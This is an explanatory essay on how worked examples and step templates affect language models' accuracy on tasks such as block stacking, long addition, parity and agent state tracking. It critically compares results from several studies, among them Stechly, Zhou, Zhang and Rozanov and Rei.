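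Accuracy fell as the stacks grew taller than the two- and three-block stacks in the examples. Stechly and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were matching patterns and had not learned the algorithm. That may understate what GPT-4 learned. If the 261 problems cover the heights from 3 to 20 about evenly, there are 14 or 15 at each height. GPT-4 solved 155 problems, so it must have solved at least 50 with ten or more blocks, even if it made no mistakes on the smaller ones. It had learned something that worked on stacks much taller than those in the examples, though not reliably, while a conventional planning program solves all of these problems.

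### How much labor a narrow prompt saves or costs

Stechly and colleagues conclude that people who write worked examples face a sharp trade-off. The prompts that help are narrow, so covering many kinds of problem takes a lot of human labor. According to the paper, only the most specific prompt keeps close to all of GPT-4's improvement, from 3.8% to 59.3%.

Their table doesn't support that last claim. GPT-4 solved 134 problems with the general prompt and 155 with the narrow one, so the general prompt kept 86% of the gain over having no examples. It kept 84% of the gain with GPT-4 Turbo, and with Claude 3 Opus it beat the narrow prompt by almost 13 points. Someone who had already written the general prompt would have had little reason to write another for stacking.

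But these problems were an easy test of the general prompt. Every block started on the table, so the model could skip the first half of the procedure. The general prompt's examples also built stacks of three and four blocks, one block taller than those in the narrow prompt, which may have helped. The first test better supports the conclusion about labor, since its problems often required taking towers apart and the same general prompt soon stopped working. Even the general prompt takes some labor, because its author has to know an algorithm for the task and write it out correctly.

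Stechly and colleagues also tried running the model five times on each problem and keeping the most common plan, which needs no extra writing. This method works well for multiple-choice questions, but here the model produced five different plans for most problems, and accuracy usually fell slightly or stayed the same.

### Addition with every carry written out

Zhou and colleagues taught addition to Codex, a 2022 OpenAI model for writing computer programs. They call their method algorithmic prompting. It consists of worked examples that spell out every operation together with the rule behind it. Their prompt contained three sums, 128 + 367, 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145. In simplified notation, the first one goes like this:

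```
Remaining: [1,2,8] and [3,6,7]. Carry: 0.
8 + 7 + 0 = 15. 15 > 10, so write 5. Answer so far: [5].
(15 − 5) / 10 = 1, so the new carry is 1.
```

Remaining: [1,2] and [3,6]. Carry: 1.
2 + 6 + 1 = 9. 9 < 10, so write 9. Answer so far: [9,5].
(9 − 9) / 10 = 0, so the new carry is 0.

The remaining digits are [1] and [3], and the carry is 0. Since 1 + 3 + 0 = 4, which is less than 10, the next digit is 4 and the answer so far is [4,9,5]. The new carry is (4 − 4) / 10 = 0.

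No digits remain and the carry is 0. The answer is 495.
```

Without the lines about the carry, the example would fit several rules. The only carry in this sum comes from 8 + 7. The correct rule, "carry when a column adds up to 10 or more", fits all three columns, but so do "carry when one digit is odd and the other is even" and "carry only from the last column". The second sum in the prompt rules out both alternatives because 0 + 9 produces no carry, but writing out the arithmetic behind each carry leaves the model much less to infer.

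The longest answer in the examples has five digits. Zhou and colleagues tested sums with answers of up to 19 digits, the length at which Codex began to run out of room in its 8,000-token window. At 19 digits, Codex got 90.5% right with the algorithmic prompt and 9.5% when the prompt gave the same three sums with only their answers. Accuracy also declined with length when the examples contained ordinary chains of thought, such as splitting 367 into 300 and 67. Describing the standard algorithm in words, including the rule for carrying, was a poor substitute for working through sums, since Codex's accuracy again declined with length.

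The researchers then changed the prompt to find out which details mattered:

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leave out the arithmetic behind each carry | Clearly lower |
| Have the model look up each digit by its position, without copying the remaining digits | Clearly lower |
| Replace most of the words with symbols | Slightly lower |
| Also give the symbols misleading names, such as "Min" for a maximum | Much lower |
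| Show only the remaining digits, the answer so far and the carry | Almost complete failure |

The prompt in the last row is a scratchpad of the kind that Nye and colleagues had used to train models. Zhou and colleagues suspect that its rigid layout stopped Codex from adding in its usual way without making the new way clear enough to follow. The scratchpad worked much better when it included the missing calculations. The extra length of the detailed prompts doesn't seem to explain their success. On a mixture of addition and subtraction, an equally long prompt filled with plain examples did no better than a prompt with six plain examples.

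### Errors planted in the examples

Zhou and colleagues planted errors in the prompt to test whether Codex was following the steps in the long examples or just taking them as a cue to add carefully in its own way. They changed one digit in every calculation, so that 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 became 8 + 6 + 0 = 15, and left everything else alone. Accuracy dropped to nearly zero. Codex could add single digits correctly, so it must have been following the steps as written. When only a minority of the steps contained an error, accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that the correct steps were enough to convey the rule.

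Incorrect steps hurt performance far less in two simpler tasks that Stechly and colleagues gave to GPT-4 Turbo. One was to say whether a coin is still heads up after each of several people flips it or leaves it alone, and the other was to join the last letters of the names in a list.

| Prompt | Coin flips (%) | Last letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 56.4 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 95.7 | 52.5 |
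| Correct worked examples | 98.9 | 51.1 |
| Incorrect worked examples | 96.8 | 48.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo apparently already had a method for both tasks and only had to be prompted to write it out. These results are consistent with the earlier findings about altered reasoning steps, where models did nearly as well with false patterns as with true ones. A model seems to follow a demonstration literally when the steps are too rigid and detailed to accommodate its usual method. The demonstration then has to be correct, because the model no longer falls back on its existing knowledge.

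### Why addition transferred better than stacking

The addition prompt leaves almost no steps unspecified for Codex, since each line shows which digits remain and what to do with them. The general Blocksworld prompt specifies less. It has the model check each block to find the base of a tower, which requires searching the whole goal, and it keeps no list of the blocks still to be placed.

Keeping complete records is not enough either. GPT-4 solved only 6.9% of the stacking problems with the prompt that checks every move and writes out the full arrangement of blocks after each one. That prompt explains why a move is legal but not why it is the right one.

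The tasks also differ in how regular they are. Long addition repeats one operation from right to left, and the next digit is always at the end of a list. Coin flipping is similarly regular, and Stechly and colleagues did find a method for it that carried over to longer problems. Their examples involved at most three people, and GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy first dipped below 90% at 31 people. In Blocksworld, the solver has to find the next relevant fact in a jumbled description. Zhou and colleagues' results also weakened on less regular arithmetic. Subtraction takes about twice as many steps as addition, and the steps depend on which number is larger. Codex got 65.6% of subtractions right when the answers had 14 digits.

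The model also matters, and not only because of its general ability. The narrow stacking prompt raised GPT-4 from last place to first among the three models, while Claude 3 Opus did better with the general prompt. Neither study tested an addition-style prompt for Blocksworld on the same model as the original prompts, a comparison that would show how much of the difference between the two studies comes from the wording.

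Stechly and colleagues also tested whether models fail on long expressions because small mistakes pile up over many steps. They used expressions such as 6 / (7 − (5)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 calculations of this kind are possible, and every model they tested got all of them right. Accuracy on long expressions still collapsed, so they concluded that the models had failed to learn the algorithm and that accumulated error was not the cause.

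A model can learn a procedure and still get answers wrong because it makes mistakes when copying the rest of the expression from one step to the next. Zhou and colleagues found this in their addition test. Codex never got a single-digit sum wrong, but more than half of its wrong answers contained a mistake in copying the second number's remaining digits. Most errors came early in a solution, when there was the most to copy, rather than in the later columns that no example had reached.

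### Using a procedure inside a larger task

A model that can add when asked may still fail to use addition when a problem requires it. When Zhou and colleagues put the addition procedure into worked solutions for word problems, Codex became worse at working out what to add. Stating a plan before the calculations reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

They then split the work between two copies of the model. The first read the word problem and marked each sum it needed, and the second, with only the addition prompt, did the sum and sent back the result. On word problems with large numbers, this raised overall accuracy from 27.4% to 55.8%. Addition accuracy rose from 61.9% to 98.4%, but the first copy set up the problem correctly only 57.7% of the time, down from 70.6%, apparently because marking the sums interfered with the setup. A user who combines a strict procedure with a task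 that requires judgement should test both parts, because overall accuracy can rise even when one part gets worse.

### Reasoning models on Blocksworld

After the first reasoning models appeared, it was still unclear whether a model could execute a long procedure. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles, one of them a version of Blocksworld. Written reasoning helped on medium-sized problems, but accuracy fell to zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a pile of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, the models failed even when the prompt supplied the algorithm.

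*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply to Shojaee and colleagues, attributed the models' failures to the answer format. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with fifteen disks takes 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves, and the limit of about 64,000 tokens left only two tokens per move, too few to write the moves down. When asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were right nearly every time in preliminary tests. They could clearly produce the procedure, but many textbooks contain that program, and writing it is easier than carrying it out step by step. The token limit also can't explain why the models' reasoning got shorter as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, since the models still had plenty of tokens left.

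Newer models did much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested them on 45 Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and on disguised versions in which random strings replaced every name, including those of the moves. The table shows how many problems each model solved.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
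| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Best conventional planner | 29 | 29 |

These prompts gave the rules of Blocksworld, the problem, a checklist of common mistakes, and two examples from other puzzles, solved with no reasoning shown. The examples could show what a plan looks like, but nothing in the prompts demonstrated how to solve Blocksworld. Gemini still often took every tower apart and built the goal arrangement from the table, which is the procedure Stechly and colleagues had tried to teach.

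This looks like task recognition, which the random names do not fully rule out. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld from the structure of the rules. But it never identified four other puzzles when they had random names, and it still solved 134 of those problems, compared with 141 with ordinary names. So it can also find a workable procedure for a puzzle it doesn't recognize, as long as the prompt states the rules in full.

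Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules of a block-stacking task and a single four-block example with a plan but no reasoning. The model solved problems that required it to extract and stack more than 100 blocks from separate towers. Summaries of its reasoning show that it listed the blocks on top of each required block, cleared them away and then built the stack. Its reasoning grew steadily, by about 47 tokens per move, as one would expect if it worked through the moves one by one.

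Gemini 3 Pro still solved only about 58% of the problems in a series that ran up to 220 target blocks. Bohnet and colleagues describe its plans as almost always the shortest possible, but also report that it solved only 21% of the problems in this series optimally. When each tower held two target blocks, the model solved about as many problems, but its plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. A user who cares about plan length might still gain from demonstrating a better method, though the researchers did not test this.

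Recent models differ in how much help they need to plan well. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on PlanBench, a planning benchmark whose ordinary Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four of its tasks, including a disguised version of Blocksworld, and adding a system of planning agents made no real difference. GPT-5.4 did much better with the same system than alone, reaching 100% on three of the four tasks.

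### Long sums in newer models

Long addition was still difficult for models released in 2025. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several others 10,000 sums, 100 at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

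Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 88% of Claude's and 63% of GPT-5's. In one, the model added the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways, so that the wrong columns lined up. In the other, it got a carry wrong when a column added up to 9 or 10. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three and an incomplete group at the end makes the columns harder to line up.

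The carrying mistakes were largely independent, so a model that misjudges each borderline column with probability p gets a sum with n such columns right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. A model that handled 98% of them correctly would get only about 74% of such sums right, even if it never misaligned the numbers.

The algorithmic prompt made Codex line up the digits and derive each carry in writing. These models could certainly explain both steps if asked, so their problem was executing them. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts and found none significantly better, but they don't describe those prompts, so it isn't clear whether any made the model show its work column by column.

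Writing out every column would also make the output very long. The prompt from Zhou and colleagues recopies the remaining digits and the answer so far at every step. That takes about 570 digits for two 19-digit numbers and about 15,000 for two 100-digit numbers, with a chance of a copying mistake each time. Running a short program avoids this. Gemini 2.5 Pro got nearly all the sums right when it could execute code, and failed only when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. For a user who needs an exact sum, telling the model to run code is simpler and safer than showing it how to carry.

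## Why the content of each reasoning step matters

Codex added long numbers reliably only when every step in its examples showed the remaining digits, the answer so far and the arithmetic behind each carry. Zhang and colleagues offer a general theory of why such details matter. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token, so in a long computation it must write out intermediate results and rely on what earlier steps recorded.

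### A fixed amount of work per token

Most language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Each token's vector passes through the stack from bottom to top, and each layer can use only what lower layers have computed for that token or earlier ones. A result computed near the top can return to the bottom only if the model outputs it as a token, which then enters the lowest layer as new input.

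Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) why this is a problem for tasks where something keeps changing. In the example of the walker on the ring of five positions, if the model works out the position after the first move at layer 10, it can't have the position after the second move until layer 11 at the earliest, because the second depends on the first. With enough moves, the model runs out of layers. If it writes each position down, it can start the next update from the first layer.

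Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify this limit. They count the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, in which each operation has to wait for the one before. For Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the chain for one token has at most 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T operations, where T is the number of tokens in the text so far. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to this bound, which reaches 11,662 at the model's maximum length. The chain contains far fewer steps that a person would call reasoning, since adding up 4,000 numbers takes 12 operations in a row.

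Zhang and colleagues go too far in claiming that all their test tasks need a chain that grows in proportion to input length. One of the tasks, parity, is to determine whether a letter occurs an even number of times. Mozer and colleagues describe a shortcut in which one layer computes the parity of each pair of symbols, the next layer combines pairs into fours, and so on. Ten layers are enough for about 1,000 symbols. A model could add up the walker's moves in the same way.

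Such a shortcut exists only when many updates combine into one, and a model that could use it in principle may not have learned it in training. GPT-4o solved 58% of parity puzzles when the prompt forbade intermediate steps, and guessing would solve 50%. So for parity, written steps make up for a one-pass method that a transformer could use but the model hasn't learned.

### Hidden steps in newer models

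Some newer designs let a model do more computation before it writes anything. One of these, the looped transformer, runs each token through the same layers several times. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses such a method, so that part of its reasoning never appears in words. Raschka, who writes about language models, explains that looping adds hidden computation, as extra layers would, so a looped model may need fewer written steps.

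The change so far seems modest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a measure close to that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and find that depth has grown slowly in open models over recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's, though they think it could be two or three times that of the models OpenAI released just before Astra. That might let a model track a few times as many changes without writing them down. For a task with hundreds of changes, it would probably still have to write out its steps.

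Designs that feed hidden vectors back into the model would weaken the argument much more. If a model that performs 10,000 sequential operations per token fed back 1,000 hidden vectors in a row, it would perform 10 million sequential operations without writing any text. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a model trained to carry a hidden state forward. On tracking tasks longer than those in its training, it did better than a model that reasoned in text. A user can't specify the content of steps that the model never writes, so step templates would matter less for such a model.

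### Choosing what to write down

While a model works on a task, its vectors contain counters, partial sums, yes-or-no flags and much other information. A reasoning step puts only part of this information into words, and in the theory, the step template determines which part.

Zhang and colleagues estimate how many templates there are to choose from. If the model holds n bits of information and each step has room for s of them, the number of possible selections is

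C(n, s) = n! / (s! (n − s)!)

With n = 10 and s = 3, this is (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120. Doubling n and s gives 38,760.

The formula counts the templates but doesn't measure how hard it is to find a good one. Suppose the next step needs one particular fact out of ten. Then 36 of the 120 templates include it, and a random choice has a 30% chance of working. If the next step needs three particular facts, only one template in 120 will work. The formula also treats information as separate items that a step either includes or leaves out, but a useful entry often combines many items, such as whether a count is even. Nobody knows n for a real model and task, so the estimate is best taken as illustrating why the choice isn't trivial.

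The main example is chess. To judge whether the next move in a game is legal, a model needs the positions of the pieces. If it writes out the board at each step, it only has to update the board by one move at the next. A model that writes only the number of pieces left can't reuse its earlier work and has to rebuild the board from the full list of moves every time. The list contains all the information needed, but the model has too few layers to rebuild the board from it in a long game.

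Users therefore have to identify two things, which Zhang and colleagues call "what each step is" and "what key information should be extracted at each step". In chess, a step is one move and the key information is the board. The researchers recommend stating as specifically as possible what each step should output. They also advise users who aren't reasonably confident in their steps to let the model choose.

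A user can check a template by asking whether someone could continue from the latest step alone. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles, includes a set-up in which the prompt gives the rules, the best strategy and the current state, and the model writes one move and the new state. The next prompt contains that new state but no record of earlier moves. In chess, a count of the pieces would fail this test because it leaves out their positions. A diagram of the board would almost pass, but castling also depends on whether the king has moved before.

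### One puzzle, two templates

In the parity puzzle, for example, the model might have to determine whether the letter "a" occurs an even number of times in the list a, b, b, a, a, b, a. The good template from Zhang and colleagues starts a count at 0 and has the model write the current count after every letter, while the poor template has it write whether each letter is an "a".

| Letter | Good template | Poor template |
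|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes |
| b | 1 | no |
| b | 1 | no |
| a | 2 | yes |
| a | 3 | yes |
| b | 3 | no |
| a | 4 | yes |

The good template ends with the number 4, so the model only has to classify 4 as even. The poor template produces seven true statements, but the model still has to determine whether "yes" occurs an even number of times, which is the original puzzle with the letters renamed.

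The running count is more than the task needs. Zhang and Ding (2024), in *Supervised Chain of Thought*, an earlier paper on the same theory, suggest writing just "even" or "odd" after each letter, which is enough for the model to continue from.

### The GPT-4o experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, without tools, on 50 puzzles for each combination of task and prompt. The first prompt forbade intermediate steps. The second told the model to think step by step, so the model chose its own template. The third supplied a good template, and the fourth supplied a poor one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

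| Task | No steps | Model's own template | Good template | Poor template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 22 | 96 | 100 | 44 |
| Parity | 58 | 94 | 100 | 42 |
| Cycle navigation (the walker) | 50 | 78 | 100 | 26 |
| Stack manipulation | 0 | 92 | 96 | 0 |
| Reversing a list | 48 | 80 | 96 | 38 |
| Modular arithmetic, harder version | 0 | 82 | 94 | 50 |

The good templates raised the model's score by 4 to 22 points over what it achieved by itself. With 50 puzzles, 4 points is two puzzles, which could easily be luck. The gain in cycle navigation is 11 puzzles, which is unlikely to be luck. The poor templates lowered the score by 32 to 92 points, much more than the good ones raised it. On three of the tasks, the model did worse with the poor template than with no steps.

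How surprising this is depends on how poor the templates were. Zhang and colleagues describe them as technically correct and usable by a person. Zhang and Ding report the same scores but mostly call the templates "incorrect". Their example for the walker is to write down the total number of forward moves, which ignores every backward move. In stack manipulation, the model adds items to a pile or removes them and must give the final pile. The example template has it write down how many operations it has performed so far, and nobody could work out the pile from that. If GPT-4o received these templates, its scores of 26% (guessing gives 20%) and 0% show that it followed instructions that could not lead to the answer. The scores are weaker evidence about templates that are valid but inconvenient.

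The two papers also report different scores for GPT-4o on reversing lists without steps, 0% in the earlier paper and 48% in the later one. They don't explain the difference, and GPT-4o's other scores on these six tasks are the same in both.

### A larger test on GPT-4o mini

The better evidence comes from GPT-4o mini, which Zhang and colleagues tested on nine tasks at four lengths each, with 1,000 puzzles per setting. They published these prompts in full. Some of the results are below, in percent.

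| Task and list length | Model's own template | Good template | Poor template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 20 | 88.1 | 95.3 | 49.9 |
| Parity, 35 | 64.7 | 78.1 | 51.2 |
| Cycle navigation, 30 | 75.3 | 84.7 | 26.6 |
| Cycle navigation, 60 | 23.3 | 38.2 | 20.5 |
| Odds first, 10 | 14.4 | 56.5 | 1.8 |
| Sorting, 10 | 15.7 | 27.7 | 20.4 |
| Duplicating a list, 40 | 73.2 | 73.8 | 66.3 |

The good template beat the model's own in all 36 settings, by 0.3 to 42.1 points. The most convincing support for the theory comes from cycle navigation with 30 moves. The poor template there is the valid procedure mentioned earlier, which converts all the moves first and adds them up at the end, without keeping a running total. With that template, accuracy fell to 26.6%, not far above guessing. In contrast, duplicating a list requires keeping track of very little, and the good template made hardly any difference.

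Even with a good template, GPT-4o mini was wrong more often than right when there were 60 moves. A poor template isn't always worse than letting the model choose its own. In sorting, the poor template did better at all four lengths.

### The "over 50%" improvement

The paper's abstract reports "over a 50% improvement" from finding the best prompt but gives no baseline. For a user, the natural baseline is asking the model to think step by step. On GPT-4o, the largest gain over that baseline in the paper is 22 points, from 78% to 100%, which is a relative increase of only 28%.

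Other comparisons do show differences of more than 50 points. The good template beat the poor one by that much on five of the six GPT-4o tasks, but no user has to choose between a good template and a deliberately bad one. In the earlier paper, GPT-4o's sorting accuracy rose from 36% with its own template to 90% with a supplied one, a gain of 54 points. The later paper's table of GPT-4o results omits sorting.

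On GPT-4o mini, the relative increase over the model's own template was above 50% in 15 of the 36 settings, though several of these started from a very low score, including one that rose from 2.1% to 15.7%. The 50% figure is therefore defensible for some tasks on the smaller model, if it means a relative increase, but it's far too high as a forecast of what a careful user will gain on a typical task.

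### What else the prompts changed

The largest gain on GPT-4o mini, 42 points, was on the "odds first" task, but the step template probably doesn't account for all of it. The ordinary prompt contains the instruction "convert the list below to odds first" and one example, in which a, b, c, d becomes b, d, a, c. Most people would say that a and c are in the odd positions. The example matches the instruction only if you count from 0, as programmers do.

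The good template refers to the "index" of each letter, which suggests counting from 0. The poor template refers to odd and even positions, and a model that follows it while counting from 1 will be wrong almost every time, which would explain scores of 1% to 2%. Much of the difference may therefore come from how well each prompt explained the task rather than what the steps recorded.

The poor template for reversing a list has a different flaw. It moves the first letter to the end and repeats this as many times as there are letters. Starting from a, b, c, d, this gives b, c, d, a, then c, d, a, b, then d, a, b, c, and finally the original list again. In the transcript that Zhang and colleagues published, the model went through these moves but still wrote the correctly reversed list. Its answer was wrong only because it dropped a letter when joining the list into a single word. The good template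 builds the word from the start, which avoids that joining step.

The model also may not follow the template exactly. In another task, it had to count the places in a list where neighboring letters differ. The good template called for the running count after each letter. In the published transcript, the model instead wrote "increment" or "no increment", added these up at the end, and got the right answer. The poor template called for "True" or "False" at each place. In that transcript, the model also numbered each "True" as it went, and got the wrong answer. Two transcripts are too few to show how often the model departs from its template, and the accuracy figures don't measure this either.

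The layout of the input can matter more than the template. In a separate test on sorting, giving the letters as a list instead of one unbroken string raised accuracy with the model's own template from 24.4% to 54.2%, because tokens no longer lumped several letters together. Supplying a good template as well raised it to 64.7%. For reversing, the list layout lowered accuracy with the model's own template from 46.0% to 39.1%.

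### How often a model chooses well by itself

Models don't pick templates at random, so the size of C(n, s) is less alarming than it would be if they did. Zhang and Ding found that GPT-4o, when told to think step by step, came up with a suitable template over 90% of the time on the simplest group of tasks and 84% of the time on the hardest group (addition, multiplication, sorting and odds first).

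At these rates, poor template choices can't explain the whole benefit of supplying a template. On the four hardest tasks, GPT-4o averaged 53.5% with its own template and 78.5% with a supplied one, a gap of 25 points. Even if every unsuitable template led to a wrong answer, replacing the 16% that were unsuitable with templates that work 78.5% of the time would gain only about 13 points. The rest of the gain presumably came from the model carrying out the steps more carefully once the prompt had spelled them out.

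Graph-of-Thought prompting has the model revise its earlier partial answers without telling it what to record. It raised GPT-4o's sorting accuracy from 36% to 80%, compared with 90% for the supplied template. Zhang and Ding attribute such gains to corrected calculations rather than better templates. If they're right, much of the model's difficulty with sorting came from making mistakes in the steps rather than choosing the wrong ones.

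All of these tasks have short, well-known algorithms, so the researchers could easily write a good template. They acknowledge that they didn't test more complex reasoning. Both models are also from the same company and from 2024, and neither was trained to reason at length.

### Supplying steps to reasoning models

The closest tests on reasoning models give the model a whole procedure. Shojaee and colleagues gave models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two groups of counters in a row. On both puzzles, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as it did without the algorithm. If the models had failed because they didn't know which steps to take, the algorithm should have helped.

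*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) used a simple rule for the Tower of Hanoi: write the move number in binary, then move the disk that matches the position of the rightmost 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its rightmost 1 is third from the right, so the model should move the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still declined as the number of moves grew, and the decline matched a formula for small random errors that add up. This suggests that the models had the right method but made errors in carrying it out.

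To solve a puzzle step by step, a model needs to track where the pieces are as well as choose the next move. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript in which Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode off, attempts a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. It lists its moves without ever writing down what is on each peg. At move 23 it illegally puts disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It then lists another 40 moves and concludes that all the disks have reached the target peg, though the puzzle takes at least 127 moves. Writing out the contents of each peg after every move would have made the mistake easy to spot, for both the model and the user.

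### A correct record can still lead to a wrong action

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of whether the content of reasoning matters. The test uses two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can either reason or answer directly. The model has to move unlocked log files to an archive and never touch a locked file. Sometimes a message says that a file's lock has switched, but not whether the file is now locked or unlocked. The model has to work that out from the lock's starting state and all the switches since.

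The experiment used 400 saved situations per model and varied the text just before the model's next command. The table shows the share of each model's attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule about locks.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| A row of dots as long as the model's reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning written for a different situation | 82% | 40% |
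| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues would predict the result with the dots, which rules out the idea that any extra text is enough. The result with the correct table is harder for them to explain. Both models still moved files that the table listed as locked, even though it contained exactly the facts a good step template would require.

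It seems that reasoning also has to connect the facts to the action. One experiment swapped the reasoning between two situations that differed in whether one file was locked. Given reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, almost as often as when the file was unlocked (45). But when only the statements about the lock were edited, the action changed in one case, so the model acted on the conclusion the reasoning had reached rather than on the individual fact.

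A written fact can also go out of date. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a new message then switched the lock. When it answered without fresh reasoning, the model moved the newly locked file 31 times with its old notes in the prompt and 10 times without them. With the notes in the prompt, fresh reasoning reduced the errors to 21. In all 21 cases, the lock had also switched earlier, and the model seems to have confused the new message with an old one. In a rerun, numbering the messages ("Event after command 4") reduced such errors from 26 to 13.

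Mozer and colleagues give a similar example from a larger model. They asked Gemini 3, in its thinking mode, to pick a number from 1 to 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It wrote in its reasoning that it had chosen 42. When the user guessed 42, it replied "lower", even though its choice was still in the text it could read.

A template that asks only for the current locks is therefore unlikely to be enough for a task like the one with the locked files. It should also ask the model to update the record after every event and state which commands the updated record allows.

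## Prompts that tell a model which facts to track

With the locked files, Qwen3-8B often failed to act on a record that was correct. This is a problem for any agent, meaning a model that acts, sees the result and acts again, often dozens of times. A prompt can tell the agent which facts to write down before every action. Rozanov and Rei (2024) tested such a prompt in *StateAct*, mainly on GPT-3.5, so the scores are out of date. The experiments are still useful because the researchers also removed parts of the record to see what each one contributed.

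### One turn in a simulated household

Alfworld is a text simulation of a household robot. The robot gets a task, such as putting a hot apple in the fridge, and has up to 50 steps to find the apple, heat it and put it away. After each command, the simulation returns either an error or a description of what the robot sees.

With StateAct, the model writes several short fields on every turn. Suppose the robot has just heated the apple:

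| Field | Entry | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Put a hot apple in the fridge | Never |
| Current location | Microwave 1 | When the robot moves |
| Current inventory | Apple 1 | When it picks something up or puts it down |
| Thought | The apple is hot, so the fridge is next | Every turn, though it is often empty |
| Action | Go to fridge 1 | Every turn |

The simulation receives only the action. The other fields stay in the prompt, where the model can read them on later turns.

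Rozanov and Rei chose these fields themselves. They had noticed that agents drift from the original instruction in long interactions, so they included the goal on every turn. The location and inventory fields track the state. For a simulated online shop, they made the location a page of the website and replaced the inventory with the current selection, such as a scent or a bottle size.

Rozanov and Rei used examples to teach the model to write the goal and state fields. They started with the sample runs from ReAct, an earlier method in which the model writes only thoughts and actions. There were two runs for each of Alfworld's six types of task. They added the goal and state to every turn by hand and corrected a few minor errors, which lengthened the runs from 352–591 words each to 484–911.

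Location and inventory don't show the apple's temperature, which this task depends on. On the next turn, the robot is at the fridge holding apple 1, and both entries would be the same if the apple were cold. In the sample run, the thought on that turn is also empty, so the model has to look further back to know that the apple is ready. A good record should differ whenever two situations call for different actions. Location and inventory are also not enough when the task is to put two phones on a sofa, because they don't show whether the first phone is already there.

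### What each field contributed

GPT-3.5 solved 77.0% of the household tasks with all the fields and 64.4% without location and inventory, a difference of 17 tasks out of about 135. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because most of the results come from single runs. With all the fields, the agent also took fewer steps, averaging 19 compared with 31 for ReAct.

These figures come from runs with a fix for badly worded commands. Alfworld accepts only exact forms such as "put apple 1 in/on table 1", and GPT-3.5 often got them slightly wrong. Without the fix, GPT-3.5 solved 50.4% of the tasks with the full set of fields, and dropping the thought field raised this to 63.0%. With the fix, dropping the thought field lowered success from 77.0% to 64.4%.

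The fix rescued about 36 tasks when the model wrote thoughts and about two when it didn't. The thoughts therefore seem to have improved the agent's decisions but made its commands worse. Writing free-form prose may have led GPT-3.5 to use natural English instead of the simulation's stiff phrasing.

In the online shop, GPT-3.5 bought the right product less often with all the fields in the record (17.0% of the time) than without the thought field (27.8%, the average of two runs) or the state field (21.0%).

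Rozanov and Rei later tried every combination of fields on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. They also added a crafting game based on Minecraft. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Written before each action | Household | Shopping | Crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51 | 19 | 27 |
| Thought | 58 | 26 | 23 |
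| State | 51 | 31 | 22 |
| State and thought | 58 | 18 | 34 |
| Goal | 63 | 24 | 26 |
| Goal and thought | 65 | 18 | 30 |
| Goal and state | 56 | 29 | 21 |
| Goal, state and thought | 68 | 28 | 31 |

The state fields hardly helped these models on Alfworld's household tasks. Adding them to the goal and thought raised success by 3 points, but adding them to the goal alone lowered it by 7. Repeating the goal raised success in every combination, by 5 to 12 points. Rozanov and Rei suggest that tracking location and inventory isn't the hard part of Alfworld. The 13-point gain on GPT-3.5 is therefore a poor guide to how such fields affect other models.

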